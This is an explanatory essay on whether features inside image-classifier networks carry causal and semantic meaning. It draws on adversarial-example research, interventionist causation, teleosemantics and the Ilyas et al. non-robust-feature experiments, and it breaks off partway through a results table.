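# Do features inside neural networks have causal, semantic meaning? Evidence from adversarial examples, counterfactuals and visual explanations

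## Features, feature space and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "bird" or "school bus". Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which are built from simple arithmetic units. A training procedure runs the network on a large collection of labelled pictures and adjusts the numbers inside it until its labels are mostly right, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Inside the trained network, researchers find intermediate quantities, called features, that seem to correspond to things people have words for. For example, one feature is high when the picture shows a beak, and another when it shows a wheel.

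Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make a network return a label of their choosing by altering a picture so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The network computes its label from its features, so if the label changes from "bus" to "ostrich", some of those features have changed too, although the picture contains nothing ostrich-like. It is therefore unclear what the features measure, and how well the names people give them describe what they do in the network.

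### From pixels to a label

VGG-16, a network from 2014 that turns up in many experiments on this subject, makes a good example. Suppose its input is a photograph of a robin. The photograph reaches the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. A layer is a bank of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

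$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Units in the first layer each take in only a small patch of pixels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, recounts the classic observation that early layers detect edges while deeper ones respond to increasingly complex patterns. After thirteen such layers, with some shrinking of the grid along the way, the picture of the robin is represented by 25,088 numbers, the outputs of 512 filters at each of 49 positions. This list of numbers is the layer's activity pattern. Three more layers convert it into 1,000 class scores, one per label, and the network picks the label with the highest score.

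Those last three layers receive only the 25,088 numbers. If a photograph of a bus produced the robin's activity pattern, the network would label the bus a robin.

Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, three locate a point in a room, and 25,088 locate a point in a space with 25,088 axes, one per unit. This is the layer's feature space, and it is called high-dimensional because it has very many axes. No one can picture such a space, but the school formulas for lengths and angles still work in it, and some of their results are very different from what we would expect in two dimensions.

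### What a feature is

An image $x$ produces an activity pattern $\phi(x)$ at a given layer of the network. The simplest candidate for a feature is a single unit, or one coordinate of $\phi(x)$. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers run many images through the network and look at what the images that activate the unit most have in common.

A feature can also be a direction in feature space. The quantity is then a weighted combination of all the coordinates,

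$$\langle \phi(x), v\rangle = v_1\phi_1(x) + v_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + v_n\phi_n(x),$$

and a single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Szegedy and colleagues picked directions at random and pulled out the top pictures for each. On handwritten digits, one random direction gathered digits with a loop at the lower left, another gathered digits with a round top stroke, and the sets looked about as coherent as those for single units. They concluded that the meaning sits in the space as a whole rather than in the individual units. (One could also conclude that a row of top pictures is an easy test to pass, if a random direction passes it.)

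Later work gave more reason to look past single units. Many units are polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds strongly to several unrelated things, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, such units become more common with depth. One explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the model they work from, the activity pattern is a sum

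$$h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_dw_d,$$

where $w_i$ is now the direction that belongs to feature $i$ and $f_i$ is that feature's value. A space with 25,088 dimensions has room for 25,088 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature picks up traces of others.

"Feature" can also mean a function of the input that assigns a number to every possible image. Any unit or direction defines such a function, and so does any more complicated quantity computed from the whole activity pattern. This definition is useful because it gives a feature a value even for images that no camera would produce.

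In all these uses, a feature is a quantity that the network computes from its input. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activation predict a concept and be causally relevant to the concept's presence or expression. The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a "beak" feature has anything to do with beaks.

### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy and colleagues stated the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the network gives to image $x$, with all $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $l$ be some other label. Then find the change $r$ that solves

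$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. Finding an exact solution is usually infeasible, so they approximated one with a standard optimiser. This method worked on every network and sample they tried. In one set of examples, AlexNet, the best-known classifier of the time, labelled varied photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

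Later researchers mostly turn the problem around. They fix a size limit $\epsilon$ in advance and look for the most damaging change within it:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \eta, y)$$

The loss $J$ rises as the network, with weights $\theta$, gives the true label $y$ a lower probability, and $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a fast approximation, $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. This method computes whether raising each pixel value would increase or decrease the loss, then shifts that value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. One such change, invisible to people, turned the label of a panda photograph into "gibbon". The philosopher Buckner retells this case in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory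 of artefacts for deep learning* (2020).

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make the network err. The computation is essential, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a very simple classifier, a single weighted sum with score $s = \sum_i w_ix_i$. For example, a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and each weight might be either +0.01 or −0.01. Each input then changes by 0.03, up or down, which is about eight brightness steps.

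Suppose first that an attacker knows the weights, and raises each input with a positive weight and lowers each input with a negative weight. Each of the 10,000 inputs then adds 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 to the score, so the score rises by 3.

If a coin toss instead decides the sign for each input, the contributions are still 0.0003 in size, but about half are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. Because the tosses are independent, the variances add, and the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, it is √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03.

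Both changes move every pixel by the same amount, but the random one moves the score only a hundredth as far. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability of "bird", the other change, which raises the score by 3, can take that probability from 18.2% to 81.8%. The random change would raise it to only about 18.7%.

The factor of 100 is the square root of the number of inputs, 10,000, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000. In a high-dimensional space, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given direction, here that of the weights. Almost all of a random perturbation therefore lies in directions that don't change the score. Harmful perturbations exist close to every picture, but random sampling will practically never find them.

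Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the square-root factor carries over from a single weighted sum to nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary (the surface in input space where the label changes) curves only a little. Their estimates fitted the deep networks they tested. They also showed that in an intermediate case, where an attacker may search only within a random subspace of $m$ out of $d$ dimensions, the change has to be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial one. With 1% of the dimensions to search in, the change is about ten times as large and may still be too faint to notice.

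On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the network still labeled about half the digits correctly, even though people could hardly read them.

The arithmetic shows how adversarial examples can arise, but it does not prove that this is why trained networks have them. Goodfellow and colleagues believed that near-linear behaviour was the main cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) still saw no consensus and proposed that superposition is a major contributor or even the primary cause. They based this partly on finding that changing the amount of superposition in small models changed how robust those models were. Researchers also disagree about whether the perturbations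 are noise or exploit patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training set. Old examples become less effective as the network learns, so the procedure has to keep computing new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the losses on original and perturbed pictures. On handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same size, ±$\epsilon$ per pixel, and the error rate stayed at 86.2%, about what we would expect from the cancellation in the linear example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats the task as a min-max problem, in which training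 looks for the weights with the lowest worst-case loss. It also replaces the one-step attack with a stronger one that takes many small steps.

### Correlation and intervention

Suppose a unit's activation is high on nearly all bird pictures and low on nearly all others. This correlation does not establish what depends on what. In a standard example from economics, people with more schooling earn more on average, but ability and family background influence both schooling and earnings, so the averages alone do not show how an extra year of school would affect a given person's earnings. Finding out would require an intervention, for instance assigning extra years of school by lottery, so that ability and background do not affect who gets them. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves unchanged everything that does not depend on it.

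To test whether a unit affects a network's output, a researcher can halt the computation at the unit's layer, overwrite its value, keep the layer's other units as they were, and run the remaining layers. This may leave the "bird" score for a picture unchanged, even if the unit tracks birds well in general. Barez and colleagues therefore treat methods that only read information from activity patterns as correlational, and Shi and colleagues reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where someone has intervened on it and measured the effect on the network's behaviour. An adversarial perturbation is also an intervention, but it changes the pixels. It can shift thousands of units at once, so the flipped label does not show which of them mattered.

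### A bird feature without a bird

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, studied how adversarial examples affect units that seem to have a clear meaning. They took the 50,000 validation pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and made ten adversarial versions of each, one for each of the ten labels to which the attacked networks had assigned the lowest probability. For each unit, they then compared the 1% of real pictures that activated it most strongly with the 1% of adversarial pictures that did.

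On real pictures, neuron 147 in the late layer of VGG-16 described above appears to detect bird heads. The adversarial pictures that activate it most show various objects, and most were perturbed so that the network labels them "bird". Pictures of real birds that the attack pushed towards other labels do not activate it. Across three networks, the more consistently a unit responded to one kind of object in real pictures, the less the content of its top adversarial pictures matched that object, and the more the attack's target labels did. Dong and colleagues concluded that such units do not truly detect objects or parts.

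In *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) estimate causal features in a late layer of a network and say they "validate semantic meaning of causal features immanent in high-dimensional space despite the counterfactuals". The counterfactuals are changes in feature space that push the network as far as possible from the right answer. But it is unclear in what sense a feature means "bird" if faint noise can switch it on where there is no bird and off where there is one.

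## What it takes for a feature to be causal and to have meaning

Calling a beak feature "causal" and "semantic" could mean several things. The feature is causal in the network if changing it changes the network's output, such as the "bird" score. What the feature tracks is causal in the world if that thing makes the label "bird" correct, rather than just often appearing in photographs of birds. The feature has content if it stands for beaks, so that a high value on a picture without a beak is a mistake. None of these claims follows from the others.

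To see how they come apart, suppose a classifier answers "bird" or "no bird", and one of its late layers contains four features:

- The **beak feature** is high on pictures with beaks, and later layers use it.
- The **water feature** is high on pictures with open water, and later layers use it too, because most birds in the training pictures were ducks and gulls.
- The **idle beak feature** is also high on pictures with beaks, but later layers ignore it.
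- The **nameless direction** has a large effect on later layers, but nobody can say what the pictures that score high on it have in common.

Real networks have a lot of room for features like the idle beak feature. In VGG-16, the late activity pattern has 25,088 numbers, which feed into a layer of 4,096 units. If $W$ is the table of that layer's weights, adding a direction $v$ to the activity pattern changes the units' weighted sums by $Wv$. Because there are only 4,096 sums, at least 25,088 − 4,096 = 20,992 independent directions have $Wv = 0$. A feature along one of these directions could track beaks perfectly without ever affecting a label.

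### Causal in the network

The philosopher James Woodward holds, roughly, that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. This definition depends on what counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer as an example. Air pressure affects both the needle and the weather, so the needle predicts storms, but turning it by hand doesn't cause one. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms, so moving it on purpose isn't enough to count as an intervention.

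Woodward therefore imposes four conditions. The intervention alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a useless drug violates this condition if being treated makes them feel better. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by another route, which rules out the experimenter who checks the air pressure. The other causes of Y must keep their values, except those that lie between X and Y.

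A researcher who overwrites a single unit can meet all four conditions, provided the new value doesn't depend on the picture. If the researcher raises the unit only on bird pictures, the "bird" score will correlate with the unit's value even if the unit has no effect on the score. An adversarial perturbation fails the condition that rules out routes bypassing the unit, because it shifts many units at once.

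Recordings of a network's activity cannot replace the intervention, as an example adapted from the encyclopedia shows. Let $x$ be 1 if the picture shows a bird and 0 otherwise, let $y = 2x + u$ be the value of a feature, and let $z = x + 3y + v$ be the "bird" score, where $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else. Substituting for $y$ gives $z = 7x + w$, with $w = 3u + v$. Both equations for $z$ fit every recording. But if the first describes the mechanism, raising the feature by 1 raises the score by 3, and if the second describes it, raising the feature does not change the score. The beak feature and the idle beak feature could differ in this way.

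The size of an effect also depends on the background. Woodward's approach measures it as a difference,

$$Y_{do(x),B} - Y_{do(x'),B},$$

where $do(x)$ means that an intervention sets X to $x$, and $B$ holds the values of the other causes. For example, suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\, 2b + f - 3)$, where $b$ is the beak feature and $f$ is a feather feature. If $f = 0$, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 does nothing. If $f = 2$, the same change takes the unit from 0 to 1. So a feature that has no effect on one picture may still be causal in the network.

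Absences can be causes on this account. A gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, because watering it would have saved it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, apply the same idea to image classifiers. They say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the picture lowers the unit's activation. For instance, a network may label a dog an Irish setter partly because the picture contains no snout typical of other breeds.

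The beak feature, the water feature and the nameless direction are causal in the network, but the idle beak feature is not.

### Causal in the world

The water feature passes Woodward's test, but it still seems to be the wrong thing for a bird classifier to use. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, offer a way to say why. They start from the pixels, without a list of candidate properties, and from some behaviour $T$ that images influence, such as a neuron firing or a person answering "yes". Hidden states of the world, $H$, produce the image, and some of them may also influence $T$ directly. To manipulate an image is to change its pixels while leaving $H$ as it was. The probability of $T$ after a manipulation is

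$$P(T \mid man(I=i)) = \sum_{H} P(T \mid I=i, H)\,P(H).$$

Two images belong to the same causal class if this probability is the same for both. The visual cause of $T$ is the variable whose value identifies an image's causal class.

Their running example has two hidden coins. If the first lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and if the second lands heads, it contains a horizontal bar. $T$ is more likely if the image contains a horizontal bar, and also more likely if the first coin landed heads, regardless of what the image shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of $T$ is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.3 if the first coin landed heads.

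| The image contains | Probability of $T$ when we observe such an image | Probability of $T$ when we edit an image into this one |
|---|---|---|
| no bar | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| a vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| a horizontal bar only | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| both bars | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The images fall into four classes when observed but only two when manipulated. The vertical bar helps to predict $T$ because it indicates how the first coin landed, but drawing a bar into the image does not affect $T$. Chalupka and colleagues call the bar a spurious correlate.

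Their Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises this pattern. For almost all probability distributions with this structure (all but a set of measure zero), the causal classes merge observational classes and never split one. An exception occurs when the horizontal bar and the first coin raise the probability of $T$ by exactly the same amount, say 0.4 each. $T$ then occurs with half of the images that have only a vertical bar and half of those that have only a horizontal bar, so observation puts both kinds in the same class. But editing an image to have only a vertical bar gives $T$ a probability of 0.3, while editing it to have only a horizontal bar gives 0.7, so the two kinds belong to different causal classes.

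With the theorem, a researcher needs only one experiment for each observational class (four in this example), however many images there are. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) says the theorem shows that we can learn the causal grouping from observational data. This slightly overstates the result, because observation alone doesn't show which of the four classes to merge.

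Chalupka and colleagues also define a manipulator function. Given an image $i$ and a causal class $k$, it returns the closest image that belongs to that class:

$$M_C(i,k) = \arg\min_{j\,:\,C(j)=k} d(i,j)$$

Szegedy and colleagues' search for an adversarial example has nearly the same form as the manipulator, but it only has to change the network's label, whereas the manipulator must produce an image that actually has the other effect on $T$.

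Nobody knows $C$ in advance, so Chalupka and colleagues train a network to estimate it. Searching for image edits with this estimate often produces images that fool the network but leave $T$ unchanged. They therefore check how the edited images affect $T$, add the results to the training data and repeat. On the bar images, almost 40% of the edits failed in the first round and about 6% after twenty rounds. By then the network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and leave vertical ones alone.

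Chalupka and colleagues also tried this on handwritten digits, where $T$ was whether people saw a given digit in the image. Ten networks, one per digit, each altered 1,000 images, and in every round 200 online annotators labelled the results, with five people per image. The error fell from round to round while the edits grew larger, because the networks had to change whole strokes before people would read a different digit. They remark that one could view the procedure as an attempt to train a classifier that resists adversarial examples.

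The visual cause depends on the choice of $T$. For the bird classifier, if $T$ is the network's own label, everything that changes the label is part of the visual cause, including water and adversarial noise. If $T$ is whether a bird was in front of the camera, nothing in the image is a cause, because editing a photograph doesn't change what was there. The most useful choice is the label people give when they look at the picture, since that is normally how datasets are labeled. For this reason, Chalupka and colleagues regard standard vision datasets as causal data already.

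With that choice, beaks are causal in the world, at least in pictures where little else shows that the animal is a bird. (Beaks don't make an animal a bird, since a lizard with a beak would still be a lizard.) Water is not causal, because painting a pond behind a bus will not lead anyone to call the bus a bird. Noise that people can't see is not causal either. But a network trained on causal labels can still learn to use water. If nearly all the birds in the training pictures are on water and nearly nothing else is, a network that relies on water will get most of those pictures right.

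The idle beak feature tracks something causal in the world even though it does nothing in the network. The nameless direction may or may not track something causal too. A researcher could find out without naming it, by editing pictures to score higher on it and asking people whether they now see a bird.

### What gives a feature content

A feature could pass both of these tests without representing anything. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses a rock and a thermometer to distinguish carrying information from representing. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. Unlike information in this sense, which is always true, a representation can be false, so any account of a feature's content has to explain what makes the feature represent a picture correctly or incorrectly.

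The simplest proposal bases meaning on correlation. Browne and Swift (2020) say in *Semantics and explanation*, a paper on counterfactual explanations, that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept "whiskers". They accept that this makes meaning a matter of degree, since many of our own concepts have vague boundaries. The proposal is easy to apply, but the result depends on which pictures we count. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a beak, and that the beak feature is high on 95 of those and on 9 of the others. A high value then indicates a beak 91% of the time. If we add 100 pictures of buses with noise that drives the feature up, the figure falls to 47%, even though the network has not changed.

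Defining meaning as correlation also gives the idle beak feature the same meaning as the beak feature. Fred Dretske's account avoids this by requiring use as well as information. Roughly, a state stands for beaks if it carries information about beaks and learning gave it its role in producing behaviour because it carries that information. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about brains. A state in one area that cannot influence any other part of the system plays no role in producing or explaining behaviour.

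Dretske's appeal to learning brings in history, which plays a larger part in teleosemantics. According to *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* (2023), the standard versions ground content in biological functions, and those functions in history, such as natural selection. The article lists Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea among the proponents. Millikan emphasises the systems that use a representation, so for a network we would ask what must be true of the picture for the later layers to do their job. Shea allows learning as well as selection to establish a function, which makes his theory easier to apply to a trained network. On his view, a component represents a property if it correlates with that property and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has stabilised. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason,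 not by coincidence.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas of this kind into tests for language models, though the tests work for other networks too. She proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations, and checks it on inputs that were not in its training data.
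2. **Use.** The system uses that information for its task. The researcher alters the activations so that probes can no longer read the property as clearly, leaves other properties as unchanged as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. The researcher finds an input on which the system fails, changes the activations so that probes read the true value, and checks whether the output improves.

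A change in output after a feature is removed is evidence that the model was using the feature only if the output changes in the way one would expect. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children". If it uses the subject's number, removing that information should bring the probabilities of "is" and "are" closer together. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output may be worse, but this is not evidence that it was using number.

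*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts a nearly identical information condition but rejects the third criterion because representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. She does this so that researchers can test her notion of representation without first settling how words and symbols connect to the world.

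Applied to the four features, the different claims give these results:

| Feature | Causal in the network? | Tracks something causal in the world? | Content by correlation | Content by information and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | yes | yes | "beak" | "beak" |
| Water | yes | no | "water" | "water", perhaps "bird" |
| Idle beak | no | yes | "beak" | none |
| Nameless direction | yes | unknown | none | possibly something without a name |

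The "perhaps" for the water feature comes from accounts like Millikan's. Later layers use this feature only to raise the "bird" score, which is correct only if there is a bird, so one could say that the feature means "bird" and is wrong about every picture of a lake without birds. Accounts based on use also allow the nameless direction to have content that we have no word for because, unlike Browne and Swift, they do not require a feature to correlate with a human concept.

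### Does the noise show that the feature doesn't mean "bird"?

Dong and colleagues concluded that units like neuron 147, the apparent bird-head detector that the right noise can also activate, do not truly detect objects. One way to set out the reasoning is this:

1. Pictures with no bird in them activate the feature strongly if they contain the right noise.
2. A feature that means "bird" is active only when there is a bird.
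3. Therefore, the feature does not mean "bird".

The first premise is an experimental result, but the second is much too strong. A hunter's wooden decoy can make a person believe that there is a duck on the pond, and that belief is false because it is about a duck and there is only a decoy. If a belief about ducks could occur only in the presence of ducks, nobody could be wrong about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the distinction between correct and incorrect representation arguably central to the subject. So a feature that means "bird" must be able to respond when there is no bird, and its response to the noise might be such a case.

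We could weaken the second premise to require only that the feature correlate reliably with birds. But then the argument again depends on which pictures we choose. Neuron 147 is reliable on ordinary photographs but not on a collection of adversarial examples, and Browne and Swift's account gives no reason to prefer one collection to the other.

However, if we can count every unwanted response as an error, no evidence could ever show that the feature doesn't mean "bird". Jerry Fodor raised a version of this worry, known as the disjunction problem, against theories that derive content from causes. Birds activate the feature, but so does certain noise, so these theories must explain why the feature means "bird" and misrepresents the noise, rather than meaning "bird or bird-noise" and representing both correctly. As the dissertation *Teleological Functionalism* puts it, content could become massively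 disjunctive, and error would be impossible.

In a neural network, the feature could also have a less artificial meaning. The noise and the real birds might share a faint pattern that people don't notice, and the feature could mean that pattern rather than "bird or noise".

According to teleosemantics, a state's content is what *should* have caused it. Training kept the weights behind the feature because its responses to birds improved the network's answers. If the training pictures contained no adversarial noise, responses to noise never contributed to that improvement, so the noise is not part of the feature's content and the response to it is an error. Adversarial training makes the case for error stronger, because it penalises the network for answering "bird" to the noise.

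This deals with "bird or bird-noise" but not with the faint pattern. If the birds in the training pictures carried the pattern, then responding to it improved the answers, and training gives no reason to prefer "bird" as the meaning. Philosophers discuss the same problem in frogs, which snap at flies and at other small dark moving things. It is unclear whether the state that triggers the snap means "fly" or "small dark moving thing", because the two nearly always coincide in a frog's usual surroundings. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* names this kind of indeterminacy as the main objection to teleological theories as a whole.

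Teleosemanticists also disagree about whether a component misrepresents when it works properly in an unfavorable environment. Harding notes that proponents of what Karen Neander calls "low-church" teleosemantics usually deny that it does. On their view, a feature whose function is to detect the faint pattern correctly represents the noisy bus as having it, and the mistake occurs later, when the network uses the pattern to classify the image as "bird".

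Fodor proposed, without relying on history, that false responses depend on true ones and not the other way round. Decoys make people think of ducks only because ducks do, and people who learned to tell decoys from ducks would still recognise ducks. This is called asymmetric dependence, and it suggests an experiment on networks. We could train the network until the noise no longer activates the feature, then test whether birds still do. If they do, the response to birds did not depend on the response to noise, and "bird" is a reasonable name for the feature. If the response to birds disappears too, the feature probably meant the pattern in the noise. But retraining changes the whole network, so we would need some reason to think that the feature we measure afterwards is the one we started with.

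Harding's third test requires a similar choice. Suppose we lower neuron 147 on the noisy picture of a bus to its value on pictures without birds, and the label changes back to "bus". Then the feature misrepresented the picture if the property is "bird", but had the right value before we intervened if the property is "bird or bird-noise". The test does not determine which property to use. Harding chooses it based on the task, which for an image classifier is to match the labels that people give. She acknowledges that her criteria do little to determine exactly what a feature represents, and that if researchers cannot change one property without changing another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

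Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the disjunction problem. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three people from Rutgers, where Fodor taught, said it was accepted wisdom there that no one had properly solved it. The blogger thought that Dretske, Millikan, Fodor and others had still made important progress. But for neuron 147, part of the question is empirical. If the noise has nothing in common with real birds, the theories that appeal to training can treat the unit's response as an error about birds. If the noise contains a pattern that also appears in real bird pictures and predicts the label, the unit may have been responding correctly to that pattern.

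## Whether the patterns that adversarial examples exploit are real

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial noise often contains patterns also found in real pictures. Most researchers had assumed for years that it contained none, and they explained adversarial examples by the high dimension of the input or by accidents of the training sample. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that predict the label equally well. Some of these patterns may be too faint for people to see, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the picture.

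### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues treat any function $f$ of the image as a feature, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label at least this strongly:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if a correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

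$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma = 0$. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

To see how such a feature can be both accurate and fragile, suppose each picture provides 10,000 weak cues. Each cue averages 0.03 on birds ($y = +1$) and −0.03 on everything else ($y = -1$), and varies independently around that average with a variance of 1. The sign of a single cue matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 cues has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign gives the right label for about 99.9% of pictures.

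Now suppose an attacker shifts every cue against the label by 0.06, which is 6% of the cue's natural standard deviation. The mean becomes $0.03y - 0.06y = -0.03y$, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. If we scale the average to a variance of 1, its usefulness falls from 0.95 to −0.95.

Suppose the picture also contains one strong cue, such as a beak, which equals $y$ in 95% of pictures and $-y$ in the rest. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and a shift of 0.06 reduces this only to 0.84, so it is robust. The most accurate classifier adds the log odds from all the cues. On a typical picture, the weak cues contribute 18 and a correct strong cue contributes 2.9. After the attack, the weak cues contribute about −18, which outweighs the strong cue, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. A classifier that used only the sign of the strong cue would keep its 95% accuracy under attack, but on ordinary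 pictures it would be almost five percentage points less accurate than the best classifier.

Adversarial training pushes a network towards the strong cue. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for a simplified problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data points, where the weight of a cue is its mean divided by its variance. If the cues vary independently, training against attacks of limited length replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

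$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ is larger when the allowed attacks are larger. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The first cue keeps 84% of its weight and the second only 7%. The second cue was informative because it varied so little, and this is also why a small push could change its verdict.

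### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

None of this shows that photographs actually contain useful, non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes:

1. They trained a network normally.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and computed a small perturbation that made the network give that answer.
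3. They changed the picture's label to the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might now have the label "dog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The new network did much better on CIFAR-10 than the roughly 10% accuracy expected if the perturbations exploited only flaws peculiar to the original network. In that case, it should have learned nothing about real dogs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) later repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got similar results.

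| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes | CIFAR-10, repeated by Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The fixed rule gives all pictures of one class the same new label, so every cat is labelled "dog". This makes the test harder, as the cue example shows. If we shift the weak cues by 0.06 and reverse the label, the weak cues look exactly like those of ordinary pictures with the new label, but the strong cue contradicts the label 95% of the time. A new classifier could do well on the altered pictures by learning either the average of the weak cues or the reverse of the strong cue. On ordinary pictures, the average gets 99.9% right and the reversed strong cue gets 5%. A network that had only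 learned to call cat-shaped things "dog" would get almost no ordinary pictures right, so the network that reached 43.7% must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

The result also suggests why adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed for one network also fools others. If several networks learn the same faint patterns from similar data, changing those patterns will affect all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The designs that learned more from those pictures were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

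### Removing features from the training pictures

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse: they removed the non-robust features and checked whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network. They could not edit such features directly, so they rebuilt each picture $x$ from a network's activity pattern. They started with another picture, chosen at random, and changed it step by step until its pattern $g(x_r)$ in the network's second-to-last layer was close to $g(x)$:

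$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The rebuilt picture got the label of $x$. Because the starting picture was random, nothing left over from it predicts the label. If $g$ comes from an adversarially trained network, the rebuilt pictures should mainly contain robust features, and they form the robust dataset. A normally trained network produces the non-robust dataset.

The networks trained on the robust dataset were somewhat resistant to attack, even though their own training included no adversarial examples. The table gives accuracies from Crawford and colleagues' replication on CIFAR-10, in which attacks could change each pixel value by up to 3 or 8 of 255 brightness steps.

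| Training | No attack | Up to 3 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original pictures | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
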